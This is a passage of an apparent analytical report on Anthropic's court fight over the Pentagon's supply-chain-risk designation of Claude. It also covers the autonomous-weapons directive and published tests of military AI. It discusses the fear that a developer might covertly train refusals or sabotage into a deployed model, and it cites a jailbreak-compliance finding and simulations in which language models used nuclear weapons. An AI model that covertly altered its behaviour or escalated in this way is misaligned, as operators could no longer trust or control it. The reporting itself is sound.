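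Nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit applied this doctrine to Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies. The court held that the listing harmed Hesai's reputation and automatically made it ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance. Together, these effects entitled Hesai to notice and a chance to reply before it was listed. A general reference to national security did not excuse the Pentagon's failure to provide them, and the court would not assume that a reply would have made no difference.

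Lin followed the Washington ruling, although it did not bind her as a judge in San Francisco. She saw no principled difference between Hesai's label and Anthropic's, and the government offered none. The government argued instead that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, because its revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight, since her injunction was in force during those months. The government also said that some agencies had not yet obeyed Trump's directive when she blocked it. She replied that what mattered was the order itself, however slowly the agencies carried it out.

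The government can postpone a hearing when it has to act quickly. If it warned a suspected terrorist group before freezing the group's money, for example, the group could move the money first. Lin found no comparable urgency here. Anthropic could not alter the models the Pentagon was already running, so they posed no immediate danger of the kind Michael had described. A future model might pose that danger, but the Pentagon decides when to install one, so it could have protected itself by installing nothing new while it heard from Anthropic.

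The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. The history of the memorandum is a good argument against relying on later review. Michael based his main warning on a misunderstanding about remote access, which Anthropic could have corrected in a letter. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued, and the government abandoned the claim within weeks.

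### Who counts as an adversary?

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it "an operational veto" and that this met the legal definition. Lin disagreed, because the statute covers covert acts and Anthropic had openly stated its terms.

The judge held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on particular contract terms, even if this makes the Pentagon trust it less. If distrust were enough, the secretary could exclude almost any supplier, and the ordinary rules on debarment would mean very little. She did not define "adversary" or hold that an American company can never be one.

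By then the government was no longer relying on the terms alone. It argued that the dispute showed Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, and that courts should defer most when officials predict security risks. Harlow also said that the law allows the government to use a company's speech as evidence of its intentions. This argument deserves more credit than it got, because when a developer announces that it considers certain uses wrong, the Pentagon learns something about what the developer might train its next model to refuse.

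Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, answered that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything and then gone ahead with the sabotage, without first taking a public stand over contract terms. This argument is persuasive about a deliberate saboteur, but it does not help much with a developer that trains a new refusal into a model in good faith and fails to mention it, or does not realise it has done so. That is probably the more realistic danger for the Pentagon, but it involves no malice and is far from sabotage by an adversary, so Section 3252 was the wrong statute for addressing it.

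### Missing steps and changing reasons

Hegseth stated in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, as the statute requires. But no document showed that the Pentagon had considered any specific alternative. Michael said in a declaration written for the lawsuit that it had considered alternatives, but he didn't name any. Lin inferred that Hegseth had repeated the statute's words without making the judgment they require. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own regulations by letting Michael write the risk assessment.

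The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. In the Ninth Circuit, such an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result. Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind with more complete information, and that Congress might have asked questions if Hegseth had told it about the alternatives. A month later, in the parallel case, the Washington majority took the opposite view of the missing hearing.

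An agency must also give its real reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence of how officials made the decision. Lin found similar signs of pretext here. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. The only earlier analysis was a contractor's due diligence report dated two days after the ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the risks that Michael later described.

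The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to begin a review with a preferred outcome in mind. Lin noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. The government's stated fear also shifted from a remote shutdown to a poisoned update, which made its reasons look less genuine.

Judges usually review an agency's decision using only the agency's own record. Lin admitted Michael's email to Amodei because it was evidence of bad faith, and used Ramasamy's declaration as background on how the technology works. She said neither was necessary to her conclusion on the statutory claim, so that conclusion could stand even if an appeals court disagrees with her about the evidence.

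The ban on all commerce with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government admitted that Hegseth had no statutory power to impose it, and argued that nobody should therefore have taken it as a real order. Lin replied that courts can still review an unlawful order. Hegseth had told contractors to comply immediately, and he never withdrew the instruction. Several law firms had advised their clients that it might be safest to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. In March, the government had also refused to agree to an injunction against the ban, even though it said the ban had no legal effect.

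### What Anthropic won and lost

| Claim | Outcome | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech (First Amendment) | Anthropic won | All except four that took no part |
| No hearing beforehand (Fifth Amendment) | Anthropic won | All except the same four |
| Unlawful and arbitrary designation and ban on commerce (Administrative Procedure Act) | Anthropic won | The Pentagon and Hegseth |
| Unauthorised orders to stop using Claude (Administrative Procedure Act) | Divided | Anthropic won against the Pentagon, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency; it lost against Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA |
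| The president exceeded his powers | Government won | All |

Lin released four bodies completely: the National Endowment for the Arts, the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and the Executive Office of the President. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence they had carried out any of the measures. Five agencies won on the fourth claim because they had taken only interim steps, such as suspending access while they waited for guidance. They still lost on both constitutional claims.

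Anthropic lost the claim about presidential power partly because it argued the point only briefly. It mentioned four procurement statutes as examples but did not claim that Trump had violated any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a president who exceeds the authority a statute grants does not automatically violate the Constitution. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's separate arguments that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and taken away a property interest.

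Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the measures were unlawful, an order setting aside the designation and Hegseth's post, and a permanent injunction. She left the exact terms to a separate order. The government had asked her to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes, as the D.C. Circuit had done in Hesai's case. Harlow said the Pentagon would probably reach the same decision again. Lin refused the request because the designation was wrong in substance as well as procedure, and because the government had not identified any harm from the five months the interim injunction had been in force.

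Lin also thought an injunction was necessary, because cancelling the designation would not stop agencies from obeying Trump's directive again. The injunction does not cover what the Federal Housing Finance Agency does as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* noted that the ruling does not force the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to another supplier by lawful means. Lin refused to delay the permanent injunction for seven days, although she had allowed such a delay in March.

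### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

The government appealed the March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. In late April the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal at both parties' request, because the Washington case might narrow the issues, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026).

Boise State Public Radio reported that the government would probably fight the August ruling too, but it is unclear whether the government has appealed. Its paused appeal against the temporary injunction might not be enough, since such an appeal usually becomes moot once a permanent injunction replaces the temporary one. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reported that Lin's injunction remained in effect after the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September.

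## Why did the Washington appeals court rule for the Pentagon?

Lin could not rule on the exclusion under Section 4713, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about hostile or deceptive acts.

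### The refusal of a stay in April

On 11 March Anthropic asked the court to suspend the exclusion until it decided the case or, failing that, to decide quickly. On 8 April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused the suspension, or stay, but scheduled the argument for 19 May. Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao, who later decided the case, all took part in this order.

When someone asks for a stay, courts consider how likely the applicant is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, whether a stay would harm others, and what the public interest requires. When the government is the opponent, the last two factors merge. The panel did not discuss who was likely to win. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, it declined to "broach the merits at this time" because the balance of harms did not favour Anthropic.

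The judges accepted that Anthropic was suffering some irreversible harm. Agencies had ended contracts, business customers were leaving, and the company projected billions of dollars in lost revenue. Courts usually treat lost money as reparable, but Anthropic could not make the government pay for these losses even if it won. The panel still saw the harm as mainly financial, as the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the panel weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

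That description overstated how intrusive a stay would have been. The Pentagon would not have had to buy anything from Anthropic. It would have lost a quick way to keep Claude out of its contractors' products, and Lin had already suspended the Pentagon's equivalent power under Section 3252. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months. However, the panel had not yet studied the merits, and a court in that position has good reason to be cautious about a military purchasing decision in wartime.

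The April order did not contradict the interim injunction Lin had issued 13 days earlier, because she had concluded that Anthropic would probably win and the Washington panel had not yet considered that question. But the order kept the exclusion in force for another five and a half months before the court ruled on whether the exclusion was legal.

### What "otherwise manipulate" covers

Section 4713 covers sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, as well as the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show what kind of conduct Congress had in mind, and that a supplier does not engage in such conduct by openly stating its limits.

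Katsas disagreed. He took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing. The word appears twice in the definition, once among the supplier's acts and once among their effects, and he did not think it implied bad intent both times. He concluded that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (The Vanguard USA). On his reading, Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, the National Law Review reported.

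The wording gives this reading some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and another item, extracting data, can be done for good or bad reasons. Congress also wrote "any person" where the older defence statute has "an adversary". The reading also fits a military buyer's concerns, because a missile defence system that does not respond to an attack leaves people unprotected even if the supplier had a conscientious reason for the refusal.

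But every supplier arranges and controls the design of its own product. The National Law Review gives two examples of ordinary commercial features that might now qualify. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and a developer that can send out updates could "manipulate" its application. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors more uncertain.

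Katsas could reply that meeting the definition is only the first step. An agency must still find a significant risk, decide that the exclusion is necessary and rule out less intrusive measures. Those requirements should protect a software company with a normal billing policy. But how much they protect it depends on how closely a court examines the agency's findings, and the majority here did not examine them very closely.

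### Henderson's dissent

At the argument in May, Henderson said that "for the life of me" she could not see any evidence of maliciousness, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She asked Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, whether there was evidence that his client was a bad actor, and he said there was none.

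In her dissent, she relied on the standard rule of interpretation that general words at the end of a list take their meaning from the specific words before them. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would have limited it to intentionally subversive or deceptive acts. She argued that the majority's reading makes the other words redundant, because Congress would not have needed to mention sabotage if controlling a product were enough.

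The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The statute punished anyone who destroys or alters a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, or who "otherwise obstructs" the proceeding. The Court held that the second phrase covers only interference with the records and other things used in the proceeding. Katsas had also read the phrase narrowly in his dissent when the case was before the D.C. Circuit. That dissent is hard to reconcile with his approach to Section 4713, although courts have a special reason to read criminal statutes narrowly, and Section 4713 is not a criminal statute.

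Henderson also worried about what the ruling would let the government do. She wrote that a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She did not believe Congress had intended that. She wrote that Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that Anthropic was an American company that built its safety restrictions openly.

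Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, takes a similar view of the law's origins. He criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats, though he accepts that legislative history alone cannot settle the matter. Some judges would not consult that history if they thought the text was clear.

If section 4713 requires subversion or deception, as she reads it, it would not cover a developer that adds a new refusal in good faith and forgets to tell the military, even if the refusal then stops a system from working in combat. The Pentagon would have to rely on testing, contract terms and its freedom to choose another supplier. It uses these tools for most defective products, but they work slowly when the product is already inside many other companies' systems.

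Dunbar suggested a reading of the statute that might have filled part of this gap. He told the judges that even if the statute covered a supplier who recklessly created a risk of sabotage, Hegseth had not accused Anthropic of that. Under this reading, an agency could exclude a careless supplier without proving malice, but it would have to show what the supplier had been careless about, and an announced restriction would not be enough.

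### The evidence that satisfied the majority

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk. According to MeriTalk, the opinion cited restrictions built into Claude that had stopped it from doing things government users asked for, and a disagreement over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected.

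By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The firm also notes that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. The government's example from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the California case involved the commercial version of Claude.

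These facts show that Anthropic can train a model to refuse, which nobody disputes. They are weaker evidence that it would secretly train a military model to enforce one of the two limits. Anthropic had enforced those limits only by contract, and the refusals the government knew about ended with the company helping the customer. But the majority was asking whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, not what Anthropic would probably do, and the possible harm was so serious that even a small chance of it could make the fear reasonable.

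The judges' questions in May suggest how they thought about that probability. Katsas said there was still a concern "that the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks fairly describe frontier models in general, so they do not explain why the Pentagon should exclude Anthropic and then sign with OpenAI, which kept control over its own safety filters. The majority must have treated Anthropic differently because of its behaviour in the negotiations, from which the Pentagon could infer that Anthropic took its limits more seriously than its competitors took theirs.

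Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, defends this inference. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written after Lin's decision, he accepts that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the Washington case, where nearly all the other outside briefs supported Anthropic.

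### Milder measures and the missing notice

Hegseth also had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic argued that ending its contract would have protected the Pentagon without labeling the company a threat to the country. Katsas doubted that the label had done much damage, because Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. He added that ending the contract and explaining the Pentagon's security concerns would have caused the same stigma.

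Neither answer is very convincing. A company's valuation can rise because its products are selling well, even while a government label drives away some customers. An agency can terminate a contract for convenience without giving a security reason, so the stigma would have been the same only if the Pentagon had chosen to publicise its concerns.

The majority had a better argument about time. The Pentagon could have reviewed its systems one at a time to decide where Claude was safe to keep, but that would have been slow and expensive, and officials might still have been unsure. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" instead, which is sensible for a buyer that no longer trusts a supplier. But this does not explain why the Pentagon could not have made the break gradually, through new contracts.

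Anthropic also complained that it had received neither notice nor the usual 30 days to respond before the decision. The majority held that any failure to follow the procedure was harmless because an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's mind. It also rejected the constitutional claim, reasoning that the government needed to act quickly and had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given it a chance to contest them afterwards.

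Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon considered Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, which gives the majority some support. But by then Hegseth had publicly committed himself, so his refusal to change course does not show what he would have done in February. The majority's reasoning is also awkward because it makes the missing hearing easier to call harmless the more firmly an official has made up his mind.

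In August another panel of the same court had refused to assume that a reply from Hesai, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, would have made no difference. The next day Anthropic sent the judges in its case a letter about a new legal authority, presumably that decision. The cases may differ because Hegseth had made a formal finding of urgency about Anthropic. The full court might want to consider whether a six-month removal period is consistent with that urgency.

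### Why the speech claim failed

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's discussion of the First Amendment. In it, Katsas wrote that Anthropic had to prove that its speech was protected, that the government took serious action against the company, and that the speech caused the action. He did not doubt the first two, but the claim failed because he found "no causal connection" between the speech and the action.

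He relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. In July 2025 the department included it in a $200 million contract. Amodei published his essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" term on 26 February. If the Pentagon had wanted to punish Anthropic for its opinions, it could have done so earlier.

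Katsas thought the insults in Hegseth's post mattered little, because such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging what the executive does. He also read the post as a complaint about the contract. Hegseth had called Anthropic's conduct a lesson in how not to do business with the Pentagon and demanded access to the company's models for every lawful purpose.

This is a good answer to the claim that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its general views on AI safety, but a weaker one to the claim that it punished the company for making the negotiations public. Anthropic's refusal and its criticism came in the same statement, so the timeline can't show which one the Pentagon was responding to. Michael's complaint about the press also counts against the majority's reading.

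Only two judges decided whether the exclusion was retaliation. Henderson did not need to consider this because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

### Comparing the two rulings

| | California ruling | Washington ruling | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Section 3252 designation, ban on commerce, orders to civilian agencies | Section 4713 exclusion only | Rules on which court hears which claim |
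| Who counts as a risk | "An adversary" acting covertly | "Any person" who controls how a product works, whatever the motive | Mainly the statutes' words |
| Evidence | A "slim" record with no real sign of sabotage | "Ample support" | Both |
| Milder measures | No document shows that the Pentagon considered any | A "clean break" was reasonable | Real disagreement |
| Motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term | Real disagreement, and a different burden of proof |
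| Procedure | A hearing had to come first, and its absence mattered | A later hearing was enough, and any error was harmless | Mainly real disagreement |
| Deference | Predictions of danger need evidence | Weighing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's job | Real disagreement |

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than their results suggest. The majority acknowledged that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reasonably found that Anthropic had no bad motive, and said that the words "adversary" and "subvert" in Section 3252 point more clearly to hostile intent. Katsas could therefore have agreed with Lin that Section 3252 did not apply and still ruled for the Pentagon under Section 4713.

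The statutes also explain part of the disagreement over evidence. Anthropic's trained refusals prove very little if the law requires a hostile actor, because Anthropic disclosed that its models have limits, but they are direct evidence if the law requires only control over how the product works. Lin and the majority also disagreed about how much proof the Pentagon needed for its prediction about future models. Lin wanted some reason to think that the Pentagon's tests would miss a hidden change, while the majority accepted the uncertainty itself as a reason.

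Lin and the majority disagreed about milder measures even though both statutes require the same finding in the same terms. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had actually considered alternatives. The majority asked whether his choice was reasonable. That test is easier for an official to meet, because his lawyers can supply good reasons later even if he did not write them down. Judges normally refuse to uphold a decision on reasons its author never gave, so this is one of the points on which the majority was most generous to the Pentagon.

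The two courts also assigned the burden of proof on the speech claim differently. Once Lin had found that criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove causation. Who bears the burden can decide the case when an official has mixed motives. Lin also had more evidence of retaliation, because Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic look more like punishment than the Pentagon's decision about its own systems does.

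The courts disagreed about procedure partly because their circuits have different rules. The D.C. Circuit generally expects a challenger to show that an agency's mistake affected the outcome, while the Ninth Circuit excuses a mistake only if it clearly had no effect. Those rules don't explain the disagreement over whether the Fifth Amendment required notice before the decision. The courts gave opposite answers to that question on nearly the same facts, and they can't both be right, whichever statute applies.

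Neither court has to follow the other. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's ruling on speech or due process, two appeals courts would disagree about the Constitution in the same dispute. Such disagreements are one of the main reasons the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case.

### What a contractor may lawfully do

A company that works for the Pentagon has to obey both rulings, and in most situations it can. Lin's ruling removed the ban on all business with Anthropic, so a defence contractor may use Claude for its other customers, including any civilian agency that hasn't used its own lawful powers to exclude Anthropic. But it may not use Claude in Pentagon work that the Section 4713 exclusion covers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer said that a single government win was enough to create risks for everyone involved.

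The exclusion applies to contractors through their contracts, according to the National Law Review. The Washington judgment itself imposes no duties on them. A standard federal clause, 52.204-30, forbids contractors from providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The Pentagon can also modify a contract to name Anthropic, or send directives and ask companies to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement despite the result in California.

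This is easy to apply at the extremes. An aircraft manufacturer may use Claude to answer questions from its airline customers, but not to analyse data for a fighter jet under a contract that contains the clause. It is much harder to say whether the manufacturer may use an accounting program that includes Claude if the program handles invoices for both. The same problem arises when one team of engineers uses the same software for military and civilian projects.

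A company that writes software for the Pentagon would be unwise to rely on the government's concession about Claude Code in the California case. That concession concerned only Section 3252, and under the clause, such work looks very much like performing the contract.

Some contractors may remove Claude entirely, even where the law lets them keep it, because separating military from civilian work costs money and a company that signs a false certificate risks a fraud claim. The exclusion may therefore bring back part of the wider ban that Lin struck down, without anyone ordering it.

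### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider or the full court to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). It argued that the majority's reading of Section 4713 "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA, which quoted the petition. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth bypassed the statute's rules on notice and response, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process, and that the court ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

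A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic. According to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026), they argued that the company's position strengthens the country's lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching. Those arguments do not help a judge decide what "manipulate" means, though they may show that the case matters to many people.

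The government filed its opposition to a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance for the full court to settle, Foretek reported. That argument is reasonable on the facts, since few suppliers will negotiate with the Pentagon in public under a deadline. It is weaker on the statute, because the majority interpreted a definition that any agency may use against any supplier of information technology, and almost every challenge to a Section 4713 exclusion has to go to this court. The apparent conflict with the Hesai decision is a second ground for a rehearing, regardless of the case's importance.

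No order on the petition had appeared by 20 November, when Morse forecast that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to overrule its panels on such questions, but they are a small sample and don't show how often it declined to do so in the same years. The court rehears very few cases of any kind, and a majority of its active judges would have to vote to rehear this one.

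If the judges vote to rehear the case, the court normally cancels the panel's judgment while it reconsiders, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic would remain in force unless the judges also granted the stay that the panel refused in April. If they vote against a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

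## Did anyone decide whether the safety limits were justified?

No one did. Judge Lin and the Washington majority ruled on what the government had done to Anthropic, and they didn't need to decide whether the company's two limits were sensible. They left open whether a model such as Claude is reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself, and whether existing law adequately restrains surveillance with AI. The Pentagon has a procedure it could use to answer the first question for its own purposes, while the second is mainly for Congress to decide.

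### Why neither court had to decide

Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was accurate enough for autonomous weapons. Lin would have ruled for Anthropic even if a flawless study had proved the company wrong in February 2026 by showing that Claude identified targets more accurately than the best human crews. The First Amendment protects mistaken opinions, and a party is entitled to a hearing whether or not it is correct. The Washington majority would have ruled for the Pentagon even if Claude had picked the wrong vehicle one time in five, because on its reading of Section 4713 a supplier's reasons for restricting a product, however good, are irrelevant.

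Katsas wrote that the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He also called it a "certainty", not just a risk, that the company would manipulate how Claude works, since it openly trains the model to refuse some tasks. The National Law Review describes the majority's test as whether a supplier might limit functionality "that the government believes is operationally necessary", so a judge applying it does not ask whether the military would be wise to use that functionality.

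Lin reported Anthropic's views on weapons and surveillance as the company's beliefs, and her account of the facts gives no error rate for either use. When she admitted Thiyagu Ramasamy's declaration about how Claude works, she said she was not admitting it "to determine the correctness or wisdom of the agency's decision", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

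The one military operation that came up in both cases might have produced some evidence. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic put in the Washington record identified it as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, thought the use immoral or illegal, or had some other concern. A doubt about Claude's abilities would have been a warning from the company that built it, but nobody established what the executive meant.

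Katsas came closest to addressing the technical question in May, when he asked Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, why the company could not build the limit on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. Dunbar said this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reported. One difficulty is that a model may be asked to identify a vehicle in an image without any indication of whether a person will check the answer before anyone fires.

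The government and Anthropic also agreed on more than their positions suggest. The government told Lin that frontier models are too opaque to inspect like ordinary hardware, and judges in the majority voiced concern that Claude was unpredictable. Both treated this as a reason to distrust the supplier. It is also a reason not to let the model fire a weapon by itself, as Anthropic argued. The Pentagon's best answer is that it wanted permission for all lawful uses and would test any particular weapon before using it.

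### Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's own tests

Directive 3000.09 sets out the procedure for such a weapon. The January 2023 version, which OpenAI's contract cites, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not require a person to approve each attack.

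Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development begins, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The weapon's developers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for instructions. A significant change to the system requires more testing, which would be demanding for a weapon built on a model that its supplier replaces every few months.

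The directive has several gaps. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those protecting ships and bases from missile attacks, are exempt from the reviews. Software that only recommends targets for a person to approve is also exempt, even if the person takes only two seconds to approve one. The directive is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it and a supplier cannot enforce it.

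Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had led the talks with Anthropic. He would also have been one of the three officials deciding whether to develop an autonomous weapon that ran on Claude. The other two would have had to agree, which is more of a check than the Section 3252 designation received, but all three answer to the secretary or the president.

The Pentagon also has a more independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 so that the people buying a weapon would not be the only ones judging it. The director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary, and a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until its operational tests are complete. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The office may never evaluate a commercial model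 that the Pentagon buys as a service, because such a model is not a major weapons programme.

The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model to decide whether it may go into operational use, not whether it may control a weapon. Lin's account of the facts mentions no plan for an autonomous weapon running on Claude, and no review of one under the directive.

That may be the main reason nobody had an answer. A model can be reliable enough for one weapon in one place and far too unreliable in another, and here there was no weapon to test. The Pentagon could fairly say that Anthropic refused before its concern would have been examined. Anthropic could reply that once it gave up the clause, it would have no part in that examination and might never hear of it.

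### An outside laboratory without authority

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main civilian body for testing frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It works with developers under voluntary agreements, the first two of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024.

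CAISI can produce the kind of measurements this dispute lacked. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. A similar study could measure how often Claude misidentifies a target, if the Pentagon supplied realistic data and Anthropic supplied the model.

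A CAISI finding would not bind the Pentagon or Anthropic. The Pentagon could still field a weapon that CAISI had criticised, and Anthropic could keep a limit that CAISI thought unnecessary. CAISI is also less independent than a court, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026, and its head can lose the job if the commerce secretary dislikes a result. But CAISI was not trying to buy or sell Claude, which made it more neutral than anyone who actually assessed the limits.

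### What tests of military AI have found

Published tests give some support to both sides. None of the four below involved Claude Gov in a weapon, and several used software quite unlike Claude.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated crises. They played 21 games over 329 turns, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. This is alarming, but it is weak evidence about reliability in Anthropic's sense. The game offered nuclear weapons as an option, the study had no human players for comparison, and deciding whether to escalate a war is a different task from telling a tank from a bus.

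Max Lamparth and colleagues did include people in an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the experts' teams. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions, and the differences varied by model. The models are now old, so the results are less useful than the method, which compares a machine with the people it would replace.

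The best-known figures on targeting come from Maven, the military platform through which the Pentagon later used Claude. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software managed about 60 percent, and less than 30 percent in snow. That was an image recognition system, and newer ones are probably better, but the drop in snow still shows that an average over all conditions can hide poor performance in some of them.

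The Pentagon can point to a 2025 Air Force experiment in Las Vegas, in which software and people separately planned responses to battle problems. According to the Air Force, experts judged 97 percent of the best program's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans. The software was also much faster. If results like these hold up outside an exercise, a rule that always prefers human judgment could lead to avoidable deaths. But the experiment was about planning, and the 97 percent figure applies only to the best of the programs tested.

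Anthropic told the Pentagon that it based its view on training and testing Claude. The company had seen the model fail in ways outsiders had not, so its opinion deserves weight. But without published results for the weapons Anthropic had in mind, nobody else could check how far short Claude fell or what would count as good enough.

### What a calibrated finding would need

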